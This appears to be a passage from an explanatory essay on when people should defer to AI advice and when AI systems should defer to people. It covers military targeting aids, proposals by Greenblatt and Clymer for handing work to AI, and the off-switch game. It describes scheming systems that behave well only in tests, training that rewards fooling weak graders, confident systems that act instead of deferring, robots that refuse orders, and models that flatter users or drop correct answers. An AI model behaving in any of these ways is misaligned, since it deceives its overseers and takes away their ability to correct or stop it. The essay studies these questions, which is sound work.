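A doctor can also be held liable for following an AI's advice if it was bad enough that a competent doctor would have rejected it. That gives her a reason to check the advice, but if the hospital leaves her no time to do so, she may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Shifting some of the liability to software makers would help. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after early December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim against its maker for a defect without proving negligence. A hospital could also promise to defend any doctor who records a sound clinical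 reason for disagreeing with the AI, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### Weapons rules that leave out the advice

American military policy addresses autonomous weapons more closely than AI systems that advise people on using force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such systems preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the strike.

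The assumption is doubtful for the same reasons as in insurance. In their example, a system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a new plan using a munition with a larger blast radius. People make every choice, but the system has supplied the options, their order and the estimates for comparing them. An analyst who doesn't know that civilians live near a target can't object to the strike on those grounds.

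These systems are already in use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention American operations in Iran, and say that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's military platform. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates a target or recommends lethal force. Operators would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully, and lawyers would have to assess the systems as they assess weapons.

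Naming an accountable person is easier than giving that person enough time to review each decision. An officer with ten minutes to approve 60 targets has ten seconds for each, even if she could be court-martialed for a mistake. The requirement for careful review would help only if commanders had to slow down when there were more targets than their staff could check, and speed is one of the main reasons for using these systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. Such records could help investigators after a mistaken strike, but they may not accurately reflect how the system reached its recommendation, so an operator would still need access to the images and messages behind each one.

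## AI systems more capable than the people they advise

An operator who can see the images and messages behind a recommended strike may still not know how to interpret them. As AI systems improve, people may receive more advice that they can't judge even when they are free to inspect it.

People can still check some of what a more capable system does. No human can match the best chess programs, but anyone can count the games they win. The difficulty arises when people can judge neither the reasoning nor the result, at least not in time. For example, a government might ask an AI system whether it is safe to build a more powerful one, but have no way to test the answer except by building it.

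All three models of authority have trouble with questions whose answers people can't check. Under mild null deference, people use only the advice they can verify, so if they can verify nothing, they can use none of it. Under augmentation, a reviewer can still reject advice, but if she can't recognise mistakes, she rejects it at random. If a system is right about 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and she overrides 100 of its answers at random, she will on average correct one mistake and add 99. Substitution depends on a track record, which can't be compiled if nobody can grade the answers.

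### Greenblatt's case for deferring

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that avoiding deference will become uncompetitive for more and more decisions. He uses deference to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the world, and could still modify the systems or shut them down. People would formally retain an important decision right, but in practice the AI would replace their judgement almost everywhere, because they couldn't understand most of what they were entitled to stop.

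His argument is largely about speed. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. A company whose staff checked every step would fall far behind one whose staff didn't. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, describes a researcher whose AI agents perform 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. Even at ten minutes per task, checking a day's output would take her about 1,700 hours. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for overseeing AI agents: knowledge of the system's limits, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. Clymer's researcher might still be able to stop the agents, but she couldn't observe enough of their work to know when she should.

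AI companies are already moving in this direction. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure doesn't show that the company has deferred in Greenblatt's sense.

The argument from competition predicts what companies will do under pressure but doesn't show that they should do it. If rivals agreed to slow down, each would give up much less by keeping humans in charge. Greenblatt himself says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better. His advice is mainly for developers who can't get that time.

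### Why he would defer early

If developers are going to defer to AI, Greenblatt recommends that they choose systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, rather than wait for the most capable AI they can build. More capable systems are harder for people to oversee during training. He also thinks they are more likely to be schemers, meaning systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

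He doubts that a smarter system's extra speed would matter much. Suppose humans need three months to prepare for a safe handover, and the work they hand over would take people another 20 months. The whole process takes four months with an AI system 20 times as fast as people, and just over three with one 500 times as fast. The slower system can also spend part of its time studying whether to hand over to a more capable one, a question it may be better able to answer than its developers.

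Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can defer to it, which is the weak point in a plan to stop just above that minimum. Greenblatt admits that such a system might need to learn from as few examples as a top human expert does. It could then study far more material than any person and might quickly become superhuman, leaving no safe stopping point just above the minimum.

### What developers would have to show first

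Greenblatt thinks developers should first rule out scheming, since a scheming system would behave well in any test it recognised. They would also have to rule out sabotage by outsiders and other reasons why tests might mislead. Most of his essay makes the large assumption that they have succeeded. He argues that plenty of work would remain even then, because an honest system can still have poor judgement.

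It would need to do good work on confusing questions that have no agreed method, and to keep doing so through the equivalent of years of human labour. He proposes several ways to test for this:

- Developers could withhold a field's later discoveries from the training data, then see whether the system makes sensible progress towards them.
- They could set it problems from research that somebody has completed but never published.
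- They could give it chances to cheat and see whether it takes them.
- They could run a trial lasting a fifth as long as the real task, so that they would have to extrapolate only fivefold in time.

He expects such tests to guide improvements but not to provide a high level of assurance.

Greenblatt would be satisfied with AI judgement about as good as that of top human experts. Those experts disagree sharply about AI risk, so many of them must be wrong about something important. Greenblatt suggests combining several experts' ways of thinking. In the LessWrong discussion of *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a reader replied that experts rarely combine their own views with their peers', so systems modelled on them might not do so either. Greenblatt answered that he had allowed for such biases. That allowance is hard to assess without knowing how large the biases are.

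Developers would also have to compare deferring with their alternatives. If deferring carried a 30% risk of catastrophe and carrying on without it carried 40%, Greenblatt's reasoning would favour deferring, even though 30% is appalling. He says that with too little time left, it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated risk of not deferring, which a company that wants to press ahead has a motive to overestimate. An outside body should at least check both estimates before anyone acts on them.

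### Trust on questions nobody can grade

Clymer asks only whether "passing the buck" to AI agents is safer than keeping the humans they would replace, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. He thinks it is if the agents match those humans at every skill that matters for safety and are about as trustworthy. He defines trustworthiness as behaving in tests in a way that represents how they will behave in use.

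Clymer expects capability to be fairly easy to test and trust to be harder. He argues that if agents have behaved safely in similar situations and aren't faking it, they will probably go on behaving safely. But developers can't test agents in advance on a task that contains years of work. He proposes moving in small steps, with agents that have proved reliable on short tasks designing the tests for slightly longer ones. Errors could build up from step to step, but he hopes the agents will be like a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds, but says AI agents could investigate that as well as people could.

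Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected in the comments on Clymer's post. He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train a system to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that holds a mistaken view about AI and offers a prize for criticism, but whose judges always choose someone reassuring. An AI system trained on those judges' decisions would learn to reassure them. Another commenter argued more generally that when a system is much stronger than whoever checks its work, training rewards it for fooling the checker.

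Clymer agreed that training agents to repeat people's current opinions would work badly, and proposed training them to copy how people improve their opinions over time. People could check whether an agent responds to new evidence about as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do. This is a better target because people can often recognise good reasoning even when they don't know the answer. But an agent could reason well on questions that people can grade and not on others.

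Greenblatt proposes measuring part of this gap by deliberately training a system with weak supervision and then having stronger judges assess it. For instance, first-year students could grade its physics answers during training, and professors could then check whether it had learned physics or only how to impress the students. If systems were reliably better than their graders, even as the gap widened, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's objection. The result would still have to hold for systems more capable than the best human judges, where nobody could confirm it.

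Some behaviour is also too dangerous to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to reject any opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they can't safely test it with a real one. They can use fake opportunities if the system doesn't notice they are fake, but a more capable system is more likely to notice.

### Should the AI defer to people?

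If people can't tell when to trust a system, they might at least want one that lets them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

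Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case she is in, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains from leaving its off switch alone because her choice depends on information the robot lacks.

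Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 43%. The robot should therefore defer even to a fairly unreliable human, but only because it is so unsure about the action. The table shows what happens as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

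| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the human errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% of cases |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% of cases |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of cases |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain has reason to defer only if the human never errs. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their model assumes less harmful human error than the one above, because their human errs mostly when little is at stake.

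Later work extended the game to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences to the robot, which learns from them. When her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain what she wants.

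This is a problem for anyone who hopes the game will keep very capable systems under control. As a system learns more, it gains less from asking, and human mistakes look worse by comparison. A system that is confident and wrong is a larger danger. Suppose it puts the chance of a good action at 99% when the true figure is 60%, and the human errs in 10% of cases. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth −2 and deferring 4.6. The game also assumes that the system cares only about what is good for the human, and a scheming system lacks that reason to leave its off switch alone.

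Smitha Milli and co-authors showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that obeys literally. But it can lose this advantage if it misunderstands what people care about. Milli and co-authors suggest that robots should sometimes disobey, but err on the side of obedience.

The test for human overrides also applies when a robot overrides a person. Suppose a person gives 100 orders and 10 are mistakes. An obedient robot carries out all 10. A robot that refuses six of the mistaken orders and three of the good ones reduces the number of wrong outcomes to seven. If it understands her wishes poorly and refuses 15 good orders instead of three, the number rises to 19. She can complain about either robot, but the one that refuses orders may treat her complaint as another mistaken order.

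### What developers ask of their models

AI companies settle part of this calculation for their models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by deceiving the people responsible for it or resisting shutdown. Claude may object, and it may decline to take part in something it considers wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. It also bars models from adopting goals of their own, such as evading shutdown.

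Unlike deference in the off-switch game, Anthropic's rule applies even when Claude is confident that the humans are wrong. Deferring will be a mistake whenever Claude is right, and Anthropic accepts those mistakes. This seems reasonable while nobody can verify an AI system's judgement from the outside, since a confident system would ask for an exception whether its judgement was good or bad. The case for the rule would weaken if developers found a reliable way to tell good judgement from bad.

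Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts written for each rule with the help of a language model, and each company's own model judged whether its answers complied. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the companies' rules differ, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems or to which company is best. Some of the failures were also doubtful. For example, one of OpenAI's rules allowed only generic advice in emergencies, and the judging model marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR.

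Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company still had the power to withhold the model, and it could use that power because the tests revealed the problem. However, a model that behaved well only during tests would have passed.

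In ordinary use, a model's respect for human authority mostly shows in how it responds to disagreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions, then challenged each answer with a prepared objection that contained no new evidence, such as "That's completely false". Across 32,340 responses, the models kept their original claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% and dropped or replaced it 17%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of responses, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

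About 96% of first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned its first answer usually made things worse. Advice can't be checked in the same way. Models referred the user to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 57% of responses about health and 49% about law, but in far fewer about politics or religion, where no profession is an obvious authority.

The models' wording was a poor guide to whether they changed their claims. They validated the user in 85% of responses, for example with praise or agreement, and openly resisted in only 2%. A third of responses included an apology, but in 59% of those the model kept its claim. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may take the apology for a correction. Each conversation included only one challenge, and a language model labelled the responses. Two human experts who labelled a sample agreed on what had happened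 to the claim only 69% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about how far the model had revised it.

Apologising while repeating the same answer does little harm when the user can easily check it, as with the capital of the United Kingdom. It matters more when a patient can't check a warning about a drug interaction. If she objects and the model apologises while repeating its warning, she may think it has agreed that the drug is safe. The model can tell her plainly that its view hasn't changed, explain why, and still respect her right to decide.
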